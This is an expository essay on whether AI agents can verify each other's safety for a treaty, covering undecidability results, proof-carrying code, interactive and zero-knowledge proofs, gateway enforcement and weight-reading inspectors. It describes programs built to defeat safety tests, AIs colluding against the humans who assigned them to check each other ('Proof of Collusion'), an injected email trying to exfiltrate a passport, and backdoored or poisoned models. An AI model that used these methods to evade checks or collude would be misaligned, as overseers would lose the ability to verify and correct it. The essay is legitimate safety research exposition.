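Turing's proof starts from a supposedly perfect test and constructs a program that makes it wrong. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, do the same for a test of whether an AI's outputs are always acceptable. The construction carries over to A and B. Suppose A has a test that reads any agent's code, passes the agent if it will never attack, and fails it otherwise. B then writes a program that does the following:

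1. It makes a copy of its own code, for instance by reading the part of memory that stores it.
2. It runs A's test on that copy.
3. If the copy passes, the program attacks. If the copy fails, the program never attacks.

Suppose B writes a program that runs A's test on the program's own code, then attacks if the test passes it and stays harmless if the test fails it. Either verdict is wrong. If the test never finishes, the program waits forever and does no harm, but A gets no verdict. B could write such a program for any test A uses, so no test is right about every program. Logicians call this a diagonal argument.

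The diagonal program gives B no way to trick a sound test. The test does not pass the program, so the program never attacks, and A has turned away a harmless agent. A sound test therefore cannot also be complete. Pérez-Acle shows that for any sound set of rules *n* bits long, there is a safe program of about *n* bits that the rules never clear. If A adds a rule for that program, the longer set fails to clear another safe program.

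### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result from halting to every semantic property that some programs have and others do not. Such properties include whether an agent ever attacks, leaks a secret or breaks a treaty.

The reasoning behind Rice's theorem can be shown with an agent that runs an arbitrary program *P* in isolation and attacks once *P* finishes. This agent attacks if and only if *P* halts. A method that could determine for every agent whether it attacks could therefore determine for every program whether it halts, which Turing proved impossible. The same argument covers other properties if the attack is replaced with a different behaviour.

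Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text. A can always check whether B's program is shorter than a million characters or identical to a known file, so the theorem does not rule out the copy-checking programs of the previous section.

The wording of a treaty affects what A can confirm. If the treaty bans attacks, A can confirm a violation by running a copy of B until it attacks, but no number of peaceful runs confirms that B will comply. Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that only a proof covering every case can do that. A duty to eventually answer every request is even harder to verify. Pérez-Acle proves that no method can reliably confirm either compliance or violation, because the next request may go unanswered and a late answer may still arrive. A deadline for each answer would at least let A detect violations.

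These limits also apply to more intelligent inspectors. Kang and Kim consider an inspector that tries possible attacks on a program in the order a trained model suggests, and gives up at some point. However good the suggestions are, the inspector wrongly clears infinitely many unsafe programs. Better suggestions let it find more violations in the same time, but failing to find one still doesn't prove that a program is safe.

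### Whether an AI has to be an arbitrary program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue from these theorems that nobody could be sure of containing a superintelligent machine. Their argument has four steps:

1. To contain the machine, a control system has to predict whether the machine's program will harm humans in the current state of the world, and stop it if so.
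2. The machine's program and the world it responds to are arbitrarily complex, so the machine must be able to simulate any computer program.
3. At least one action available to the machine harms humans. It could therefore run any program *P* and then take that action.
4. A control system that always predicted correctly would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that the theorems rule out only a method that works for every program, while an inspector wants to know about a particular one. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers could also design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs as part of its own operation. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry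 out any program, but this does not make people unpredictable in principle.

CSER's logic is right, because a machine that can run any program may still be easy to prove harmless, for example if nothing connects it to a weapon. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) also draw conclusions about behaviour from expressive power. They argue in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* that any sufficiently expressive AI will act in undecidable and unpredictable ways. Even if that is true of the AI's behaviour as a whole, A may need to predict only the part that the treaty covers.

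Restricting the question to a single program does not guarantee an answer. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent proof system containing basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, including its own consistency. An agent could, for example, search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and attack if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the agent is harmless, but nobody can prove this from those axioms alone. A verifier would need to trust stronger axioms, and those would fail to prove that some other harmless agent is harmless.

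Proving whether even a tiny program halts can be difficult. Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 machines with only five internal states each. Researchers believed these machines would run forever but had not proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the five-state machines with a computer-checked proof. The halting problem remains undecidable in general, even though people solved each of these cases.

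CSER adds that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs support this, since the difficult cases were atypical and came from programs designed to be difficult. B has no reason to make that effort if it wants a treaty. Ordinary complexity is probably the bigger problem for A, and CSER concedes that real AI systems may be hard to predict in practice. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero. Their remaining claim is that the rate cannot be exactly zero for a checker that has to give a verdict on every program.

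### Soundness, completeness and speed

A test that takes longer than the treaty lasts is useless. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no test of alignment over an unlimited range of inputs can be sound, complete and *tractable*. A tractable test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. A test can have any two of these properties:

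| Properties kept | Property given up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Tractable | Exact solvers such as Marabou, which can take exponential time |
| Sound and tractable | Complete | Tools such as α-β-CROWN, which prove bounds on a network's outputs over a limited range of inputs |
| Complete and tractable | Sound | A test that passes every system |

One half of Agarwal's argument depends on how hard the computation is. Today's language models have a fixed context window and finite numerical precision, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Agarwal relies instead on a proof that checking even simple properties of common neural networks is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can do this quickly in every case. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a stronger result for one type of transformer, the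 design behind most language models, where checking simple properties can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. But Großmann notes that these results describe the worst cases and don't show that every restricted system is hard to check.

The other half of the argument concerns the number of inputs a test can try. Agarwal's example is a program that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold. The program counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Programs with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same answers except between those two values, so an inspector that tests no input in that interval can't tell them apart. But an inspector with the code can read the threshold. This half of the argument therefore limits only black-box inspection, and A and B can give each other more access than that.

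Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, reaches the same three-way conflict without relying on a limited number of queries. The argument has two parts, one for a single machine and one for all machines:

- **One known, finite machine.** An inspector can decide by exhaustive search whether the machine is safe. But Gumbau Mezquita holds that describing the safety of a self-improving AI requires a very expressive logic. In the worst case, checking a statement in that logic is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. No quick method then exists if P ≠ PSPACE, another widely believed assumption. Gumbau Mezquita compares this to chess, which has a finite number of positions (about 10<sup>44</sup>) but is far too large to solve by going through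 them all.
- **Every possible finite machine at once.** By a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, no algorithm can decide which safety statements hold on all of them.

A treaty need not meet either premise. "Never send a launch command" is a much simpler requirement than good conduct in general, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that some statements in the logic are not hard to check. A also needs to check only the machine that B owns. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a self-improving AI might turn into any other AI. That is a reason not to rely on an old inspection, but it doesn't show that A can't inspect B's machine today.

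### Checking the checker

Yampolskiy's *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) gives another argument for pessimism, which would apply even if the halting problem were solvable. It argues that a proof can be trusted no more than whoever or whatever checked it. On this view, any checker may contain mistakes and so needs a checker of its own, without end, which means confidence can approach certainty but never reach it.

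An agent does not need certainty to sign a treaty. If each of three checkers misses one bad agent in a thousand, and their mistakes are independent, only one bad agent in a billion gets past all three. But the checkers may all miss the same bad agents, for example because they have the same design, and adding more of them would then achieve little.

Gumbau Mezquita's version concerns AIs that supervise other AIs. A supervisor weaker than the agent it inspects sees only part of what the agent might do, while one that could see everything would have to be a general AI too, and so just as hard to verify. Adding more layers of supervisors still leaves the top one unverified.

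*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds that undecidability remains even if the inspector has help from an oversight method such as a debate between AIs. It treats the method as an oracle, a source of answers that the inspector can consult. By a theorem that Emil Post proved in 1944, the inspector still cannot solve the halting problem for programs that can consult the same oracle.

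The regress arises only if the supervisor must reach a verdict on anything the agent might do. A supervisor that may reject whatever it can't classify can be far simpler than the agent; for example, it can be a small proof checker. Gumbau Mezquita also assumes that each supervisor keeps rewriting itself, which a fixed program does not do. In mutual verification, A can act on the result of its own test without B certifying that test, so a long chain of supervisors may never arise.

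### Finite machines

Turing's and Rice's theorems apply to machines with unlimited memory, which no physical computer has. A machine with *M* bits of memory can be in at most 2<sup>*M*</sup> states. If it receives no input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same cycle forever. A could therefore run a copy of the machine for 2<sup>*M*</sup> steps, and if the copy has not attacked by then, it never will.

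The table gives the time this would take at 10<sup>18</sup> steps per second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers.

| Memory of the inspected machine | Number of states | Time to go through them |
|---|---|---|
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 1 second |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2 weeks |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 40,000 years |
| 1,000 bits | 1.1 × 10<sup>301</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>275</sup> years |
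| 1,000,000 bits | about 10<sup>301,030</sup> | about 10<sup>301,004</sup> years |

Melo and colleagues suggest limiting the number of steps to about 2<sup>80</sup>, which is the number of possible states of ten bytes of memory. A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so its number of possible states has about 2.4 billion digits. No increase in intelligence or computing power would make it possible to search that many states.

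A smarter method can do much better on many programs, but not on all. Suppose the treaty lasts for *T* steps and A has a test that is always right about those steps and always finishes well before *T*. B's program could then run the test on itself and still have time to do the opposite of the result, making the test wrong. Pérez-Acle uses this argument to prove that, for some programs, an always-correct test takes about as long as running the program for all *T* steps.

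The search through all states also requires A to have more memory than B, because A must hold a copy of B's state and count the steps. Melo and colleagues note that checking the larger computer would take a still larger one. A and B can't each have more memory than the other, so they could inspect each other this way only if each agreed to inspect just a small part of the other.

### The burden of being easy to check

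Even after these replies, no test is both sound and complete for every program. A has to tolerate some errors or turn away some harmless agents. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper doesn't need to classify every program if it has a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Programs in between may go either way. DUPOC already works like this, since it defects whenever it finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate. Refusing means losing the treaty, which in the earlier game leaves each side with 1 instead of 3.

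B therefore has a reason to write its program in a form that A can check. Melo and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One is to start from a finite set of components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties, which yields infinitely many provably safe systems. The other is to add a small filter program that checks each output before it takes effect and replaces any forbidden one with a harmless default. A then doesn't need to understand the system that produces the outputs, as long as that system always finishes running and the filter correctly identifies forbidden outputs.

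An AI agent, however, usually runs in a loop and may never finish. Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that forces it to stop after a fixed number of steps. They argue that this makes its other properties decidable too, but that also requires limiting its inputs. For example, a program could take an even number above 2, check whether it is the sum of two primes, and attack if it is not. This program always finishes, but it is safe for every input only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

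Restrictions like these may make an agent less capable. A filter written in a simple language blocks any decision that the language can't describe, and Gumbau Mezquita points out that limiting how far ahead an agent plans prevents it from considering long-term consequences. Alfonseca and colleagues think restricted programs could never handle problems like epidemics or climate change. CSER disagrees, arguing that the problems people want an AI to solve are not arbitrary. Neither side measured how much capability an agent would lose.

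The loss probably depends on what the treaty bans. If it bans launch commands, a simple filter can detect them, and B can keep an incomprehensible planner behind the filter and lose little. If it bans preparing an attack, the filter has to determine whether an order for steel or a new piece of software is part of the preparation. That may take nearly as much intelligence as the planner has, which would make the filter as hard to check as the planner. B could instead accept a cruder rule, such as a cap on its steel purchases, and give up some peaceful projects along with the military ones.

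## Proofs supplied by the agent being inspected

If B wants the treaty, it can write its program in a form that A can check and also give A a formal proof that the program is safe. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because B needs a proof about only one program, which it may have designed with that proof in mind. A then only has to check the proof, which is usually far easier than finding it.

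### Proof-carrying code

Operating systems faced a small version of this problem in the 1990s. Programmers wanted to run pieces of their own code inside the kernel, the core of the system, where one bad instruction can crash the whole machine. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), proposed that whoever supplies the code should also supply a proof that it is safe. The method has four steps:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, which lists the operations the code may perform and the conditions for each, such as which memory addresses it may read.
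2. A fixed procedure goes through the code instruction by instruction and produces a logical formula called the verification condition. If the formula is provable, the code obeys the policy.
3. The supplier finds a proof of the formula and attaches it to the code.
4. The receiver computes the formula again from the code it received, checks the proof against it, and runs the code only if the proof is valid.

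The receiver computes the formula that must be proved, so the supplier can't substitute an easier one. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered code still obeys the policy. The receiver doesn't need to know who wrote the code.

Loops are the difficult part because they may run any number of times. The supplier has to state a *loop invariant*, a fact that is true at the start of every pass. Necula's example adds up the numbers in a list, and its invariant is that one register holds a valid list and another holds a whole number. If the invariant is true at the start and each pass preserves it, it is true after any number of passes, so a short proof can cover infinitely many runs.

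The checker can be very small. Necula described a simple version of its core rules as "a couple of pages of code". In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, the receiver has to trust only the safety policy and a C program short enough for a person to examine in machine language. This largely answers the worry from the previous section that every checker needs its own checker.

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) had already tried the method on four packet filters, short programs that pick out the network traffic an application needs. The policy let a filter read only the packet and a small scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. The filter also had to leave certain registers alone and jump only forwards, which guarantees that it finishes. Their theorem prover, which they called a toy, found a proof in 5 to 10 seconds when it needed no human help.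 Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, thousands of times less.

But packet filters are tiny, and Necula doubted that the approach would scale to programs of realistic size, mainly because good invariants are hard to find. He thought compilers that produce a proof along with the code were more promising. The supplier can also change the code to make the proof easier. For instance, B could add a filter like those in the previous section and prove only that no launch command gets past it.

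### Checking a claim with random questions

Some claims have no proof short enough to read. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with modest computing power asks a prover with unlimited power questions chosen partly at random. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover has at most a small probability of convincing it of a false one. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985.

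Suppose B claims that no input of *n* bits makes its program attack within a fixed number of steps. At 300 bits there are about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> inputs, so A can't try them all, but it can use the *sum-check protocol*. The parties first write the program as a polynomial *g* that equals 1 for inputs that cause an attack and 0 for the others. B is then claiming that *g* adds up to 0 over all inputs.

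For a small example, take a program that attacks only when both of its two input bits are 1. The polynomial is *g* = *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, and the true sum over the four inputs is 1. If B falsely claims that the sum is 0, the exchange goes as follows:

1. A asks for the sum over *x*<sub>2</sub> alone, as a formula in *x*<sub>1</sub>. The correct answer is *x*<sub>1</sub>. But its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which would expose the lie, so B has to send a false formula, say 0.
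2. A picks a random number *r* from a range of about a billion and asks B to defend its formula at *x*<sub>1</sub> = *r*. B's formula gives 0 there and the correct one gives *r*. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so whatever false line B sent, the chance that it is right at *r* is at most one in a billion.
3. A now asks for a formula in *x*<sub>2</sub>, with *x*<sub>1</sub> fixed at *r*. To support its previous answer, B has to send another false line. A picks a second random number *s*, computes *g*(*r*, *s*) = *rs* itself, and almost certainly finds that B's line gives something else.

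The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the numbers manageable. A real program needs more variables and a more complicated polynomial. But each extra variable adds only one round of questions, while each extra input bit doubles the number of inputs.

*Lecture Notes 22*, from a Boston University course, gives 13 December 1989 as the date of the result that this works for counting problems. Thirteen days later, Adi Shamir extended it to everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. He published the theorem in *IP = PSPACE* (1992). The paper's title also reflects the converse, that interactive proofs with a single prover can't go beyond this class.

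The theorem weakens one argument from the previous section, that A cannot verify safety because checking it may be PSPACE-hard. A could check even those claims quickly with B's help. However, the theorem assumes that the prover has unlimited computing power. In the worst case, an honest B would have to add up *g* over all 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> inputs before it could answer the first question, which no physical agent can do. It doesn't matter much if B is far more capable than A, but B can convince A only of what B has established about itself.

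Thaler's *Verifiable Computing* distinguishes interactive proofs, which are sound against any prover, from *arguments*, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power. The sum-check protocol is an interactive proof, so B's intelligence doesn't help it cheat unless it can predict A's random numbers. Most practical systems use cryptography to shorten the exchange and are only arguments, so their security against a superintelligent prover depends on whether it can break the cryptography.

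A also has to carry out each check exactly. *Trust but Verify* (2026) borrowed the structure of an interactive proof but used a language model to verify another model's reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the verifier's verdicts were close to chance. The paper attributes this to a verifier near the limit of its knowledge rejecting good arguments and accepting bad ones. A superintelligent inspector would know more, but it would also face better arguments, so it is safer to rely on arithmetic than on judgement.

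### Reading a few places, and keeping the code secret

*Probabilistically checkable proofs* let A check a long proof without reading all of it. A standard transformation rewrites any formal proof as a longer text in which a false claim causes errors in many places, and A reads a few places chosen at random. If one such check catches a false proof half of the time, the probability that forty independent checks all miss it is about one in a trillion. B must fix the whole text before A chooses where to look, which B can do by giving A a hash of the text. B still has to find the original proof and write out the longer version.

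B may also be unwilling to show A its code, since the code could reveal weaknesses. *Zero-knowledge proofs* avoid this. Beame, in lecture notes from the University of Washington, describes them as protocols that convince another party of some property without revealing additional information. In a textbook example, B wants to show that it can colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match, without giving away the colouring:

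1. B swaps the three colours around at random and covers every region.
2. A picks a border, and B uncovers the two regions on either side.
3. If the colours differ, they repeat the process with a new random swap.

A sees only two different colours in a random arrangement each round, which tells it nothing about the rest of the map. If B has no valid colouring, at least one border is wrong in every round. On a map with 100 borders, B would then have about a two-in-a-billion chance of passing 2,000 rounds. The method works for any claim with a reasonably short proof, because any such claim can be translated into a map-colouring problem. In a digital version, cryptographic commitments replace the covers.

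B could therefore give A a hash of its program and prove that the program with this hash never sends a launch command. The forum post *Proof of Collusion* combines these tools into one procedure. Two AIs negotiate terms, then each analyses itself, proves that it will keep them, compresses the proof and hides its code. The post warns that AIs assigned to find faults in each other's work for humans could use this to conspire, though it acknowledges gaps in its arguments. A commenter, Nisan, objects that such a proof shows only that an AI possesses a program with the right property, and a different program may be the one that acts.

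### The cost of proving what a neural network did

Researchers have built zero-knowledge proofs for language models. The prover commits to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and proves that a given output came from running those weights on a given input. Several recent papers measure how long this takes for one forward pass, a single run through the network. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tests small GPT-2 models on an ordinary processor. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers proofs of passes over 512 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *DiFR* (2025) give figures for an earlier system, zkLLM.

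| Source of the figure | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Small, 16 tokens | 104 seconds |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large, 16 tokens | 526 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Four models with 1 to 2 billion weights, 512 tokens | 41 to 59 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Largest model, 13 billion weights, 512 tokens | 131 seconds |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama-2-7B, with zkLLM | 388 seconds |
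| *DiFR* | LLaMA-2-13B, with zkLLM | 803 seconds |

These figures are only roughly comparable because they cover different operations on different hardware. They do suggest that proving is getting faster and that proving time grows more slowly than model size. In the *zkLLMPoT* tests, a model 104 times as large took 8.3 times as long. But the proving times in the table still run from 41 seconds to more than 13 minutes, for computations that a modern graphics chip finishes in well under a second. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply with zkLLM, one token at a time, would take about 18 days.

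Checking a proof takes much less computation than producing one. A zkLLM proof for Llama-2-7B is 183 kilobytes and takes 2.36 seconds to verify. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the work into separate proofs of a few kilobytes for each layer of the network, so many machines can produce them at once. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a protocol in which the prover reveals only the values along one path through the network. This protocol cuts checking to about 12 milliseconds and nearly eliminates the proving time, but the proof grows to 3.4 megabytes and one check can miss a false value off the path.

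Each of these proofs shows that certain weights produced a certain answer in a single run, but A wants to know what the weights will produce next year. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) notes that work in this field has mostly proved that computations were performed correctly and has rarely established statistical guarantees about the models. A statistical guarantee would be more useful to A, but a model that behaves well on 99.99 percent of inputs may still attack when it receives the one input B is waiting for.

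Another approach is to make the model prove each of its answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes Self-Proving Models, by Amit and colleagues, in which a trained model has to convince a fixed verifier every time it answers. The verifier is sound against every prover, so a badly trained model has its answers rejected and can't get wrong ones accepted. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that people have to write such verifiers by hand. This means someone has to define exactly what counts as a correct answer.

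### Proving each action at a gateway

*Proof-Carrying Contracts*, published in October 2026, applies the same idea to actions. The agent can be any neural network, and nobody has to prove anything about it. It runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and can affect the world only through a fixed list of tools, such as one for booking hotels. Each use of a tool needs its own proof, and the Airlock writes the statement that the agent has to prove.

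Let C(*s*) mean that the state *s* complies with the contract, and let D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) mean that using the tool with input *i* in state *s* could lead to state *s*′. The Airlock may carry out the action in state *s* if

∃*s*′ D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) and ∀*s*′ (D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) → C(*s*′)).

The first half requires the model of the tool to cover the action. Otherwise, an action missing from the model would pass automatically, because it would have no listed outcomes. The second half requires every state the action could lead to, including intermediate states, to comply with the contract. The agent sees only part of the state, so it has to prove the statement for every compliant state that fits what it sees. It also has to allow for changes that happen while it searches for the proof.

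In the paper's travel example, a family hires a travel agency's agent, and the Airlock holds the passport and a fee of €300. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock refuses. The hotel is then rated 5 out of 10, using an AI model and a prompt that both sides had agreed on. Asking again returns the same recorded answer. The agent books a hotel rated 8 for €900. Later, an email tells it to send the passport to an unapproved address, and the Airlock refuses that too, without having to recognise the email as an attack. Once the agent has booked all three nights and the visa has come through, it proves that the job is complete and the Airlock releases the fee without asking the family. If the consulate had refused the visa, or 30 days had passed, the family would have got the €300 back.

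Proofs allow the agent more freedom than fixed rules would. A rule of at most €600 a night would keep a three-night trip under the €2,000 limit, but it would forbid one night at €900 followed by two at €500, which also stays under the limit. The Airlock can enforce conditions that no algorithm can decide in general, because it only checks proofs. But it also blocks safe actions if the agent can't find a proof in time.

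*Proof-Carrying Contracts* formalises its main theorem in Lean. Under the theorem's seven assumptions about the checker, the tools and the Airlock, the contract's conditions hold at every moment for any agent, even a malicious one. The paper does not measure how long agents take to find the proofs, how often they fail, or how much useful work they complete. It leaves these questions to a later evaluation, so nobody knows yet whether the method is practical.

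### From a formal property to a treaty obligation

The Airlock enforces conditions on its own records, but a treaty sets conditions on the world. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* names two requirements that connect the records to the world. *Fidelity* means the records keep describing the world correctly. *Adequacy* means that whenever the records meet the conditions, the world is as the parties wanted. A contract that asks for a flight and a hotel but doesn't require matching dates fails adequacy, because accurate records can meet its conditions even when the trip is useless.

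A disarmament treaty has both problems on a larger scale. Nothing in B's code corresponds to "preparing an attack", so the parties need a stand-in, such as the previous section's cap on steel purchases, extended to other materials. Fidelity depends on whether the sensors and delivery records are accurate, which no proof about B's software can establish. Adequacy depends on whether the list of materials covers every way of building a weapon, including ways not yet invented. A superintelligent B that wanted to cheat would look for a way the list doesn't cover.

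For terms that are hard to define, A and B could appoint a judge, like the model that rates hotels. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* acknowledges that a hotel could write its description to win a good rating, and suggests testing the judge on misleading examples beforehand. That may be enough for hotels, but if a fixed judge had to decide whether a reactor is civilian, an opponent would have years to find a description that fools it.

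The paper handles each remaining assumption by proving it, making someone responsible for it, reducing the risk, or accepting the risk. Assigning responsibility works for a payment company because the company can be sued. A and B have no court to enforce that responsibility, so accepting it would amount to making another promise.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can act only through the Airlock. B already owns factories and computers, so it would be harder to seal off than a program that books hotels, and any action it takes outside the Airlock needs no proof. Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* presents a related system for agents that can't read each other's code, a wrapper that binds each agent to the cooperation it has declared. Its guarantee also requires all the agents to go through the wrapper. Neither system reveals anything about goals. B could pass every check while hoping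 that the treaty fails, and the Airlock stops enforcing the conditions when the contract ends.

B could try to avoid the gateway by proving something about its whole mind, but such a proof may be too long to write down. Packet filters have short proofs because people wrote them to do one simple thing for reasons they could state, whereas training produces billions of weights without stating any invariants. Also, if every program that is harmless on all inputs of a given length had a reasonably short proof of this, the problem classes NP and coNP would be equal, and most computer scientists believe they are not. Some harmless networks therefore probably have no short proof that they are harmless. An interactive proof would keep the exchange short even for these networks, but B would still have to do an enormous calculation to produce its answers.

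No theorem shows that the networks people actually train are among these cases. The evidence is mostly experience and opinion, such as the prediction, in a reply to *Proof of Collusion*, that formal verification of neural networks will be "extremely hard". ARIA, a British government research agency, is funding tools that let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified software and other artifacts much faster and at a much larger scale. Such tools would make proofs easier to find where manageable ones exist. They would probably help B most if B gave control of its weapons to a small program written for the purpose, and proved that this program, rather than B itself, meets the treaty's conditions.

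## Reading goals from a neural network's weights

A small treaty program covers only what somebody thought to write down, so A would still like to know what B itself wants. Suppose B is a neural network and gives A all its weights. A can then run B on any input and look at every intermediate value in the calculation. This is more complete access than any neuroscientist has ever had to a human brain, but it doesn't tell A what B's goals are.

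### Why the weights do not state a goal

Training adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network until the network's outputs score well. Any goal the network ends up with is a pattern in what these numbers do together, whereas a hand-written trading program might have a line of code that makes it maximise profit. Many parts of the network may contribute to one goal, and each may do other things as well.

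Very different weights can also produce the same behaviour. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, reordered the hidden units (the intermediate neurons) of two small networks and flipped the signs of half of them. This changed every weight but not what the networks computed. To recognise a goal, A therefore has to work out what the weights compute rather than look for familiar values.

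Goals may depend on context too. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave language models hidden behaviours for auditors to find. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Similarly, B might keep treaties with equals but break them with much weaker partners. If B has never had such a partner, its past behaviour won't reveal this.

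### Proving a property for every input

A could start with something more modest than a goal, such as a proof that no input in a certain range makes the network order a launch. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. A network with two of them could compute

max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*).

If *x* is positive, the first term is *x* and the second is 0. If *x* is negative, the first term is 0 and subtracting the second gives *x* again, so the network always returns its input. Each case is easy to analyze because the calculation within it is linear, but a network with *n* ReLUs can have up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> for 300 ReLUs.

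*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the problem is still hard when the network has only one hidden layer and a single output. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states that networks with smooth units are at least as hard to verify.

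A particular network may be much easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues built a solver that splits the problem into cases only when necessary, and found that it could often ignore many of the ReLUs. They ran it on 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The solver proved, for example, that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away.

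However, a 300-unit network is tiny compared with a language model. The aircraft property was also easy to write down, because the network's inputs describe where the other aircraft is. Nobody knows how to write "intends to break the treaty" as a condition on B's inputs and outputs.

### Finding the parts responsible for a behaviour

A could instead look for a *circuit*, a subset of neurons that reproduces some behaviour on its own. If a small circuit determined how B treats its agreements, A could study that circuit and ignore the rest of the network. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows how hard such searches are in the worst case.

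| What the inspector looks for | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that gives the network's output on one known input | NP-complete |
| A circuit of limited size that gives the network's output on every input | Harder still (Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete) |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output on one known input | NP-complete |
| Neurons that respond to one list of inputs and not to another | Fast |
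| A circuit of any size that gives the output on one known input, plus one neuron it can't do without | Fast |

The hard problems stay hard for shallow networks, and settling for an approximately smallest circuit doesn't make them tractable either.

The last search in the table is fast because A can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons left just before the change form a circuit, and the neuron removed last is essential to it. But the circuit may contain many neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method mostly finds circuits like these, which would explain why a circuit can match the network on the inputs researchers tried and fail on others. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that just rewording the prompts can change which circuit a method finds. A circuit that matches B's behaviour on every input A tried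 may therefore be missing the neurons that would matter in a crisis.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes these searches easier than the worst case, but they interpret existing experiments as evidence against this. B can also choose a design that makes the searches easier or harder.

### AI systems that read weights

AI inspectors have become much better at this. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could tell from small networks' raw weights what the networks did. Other researchers tested the claim within weeks.

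In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave Astra 1,461 problems about small networks, and it solved 83 percent. It solved all 448 in which the weights alone determined the answer. In some of these, a network contained six counters and Astra had to find how many steps each output took to repeat, which could be more than 10<sup>13</sup>. Astra read the length of each counter's cycle from the weights and calculated the answer without running the network. So an inspector can sometimes avoid an impractically long simulation by understanding the mechanism.

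Of Astra's 243 failures, 241 involved trained networks, and in 228 the answer depended on how the network behaved on real data that Astra had not seen. Questions about B's goals are of this kind because they concern what a trained network will do in situations that haven't happened yet. But performance is improving quickly. On 30 of the hardest problems, Astra solved 13 and its successor, Astra 6.2, solved 29.

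Recognising that something is wrong with a model seems easier than finding out what. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Astra could pick out sabotaged language models from their weights without running any code. Astra found a small model poisoned during training in 10 of 10 runs, one poisoned after training in 7 of 10, and a malicious add-on in 23 of 32. It never described the malicious behaviour or found the input that triggered it. Detection of this kind might give A enough reason to refuse a treaty, but A could not tell B what to fix.

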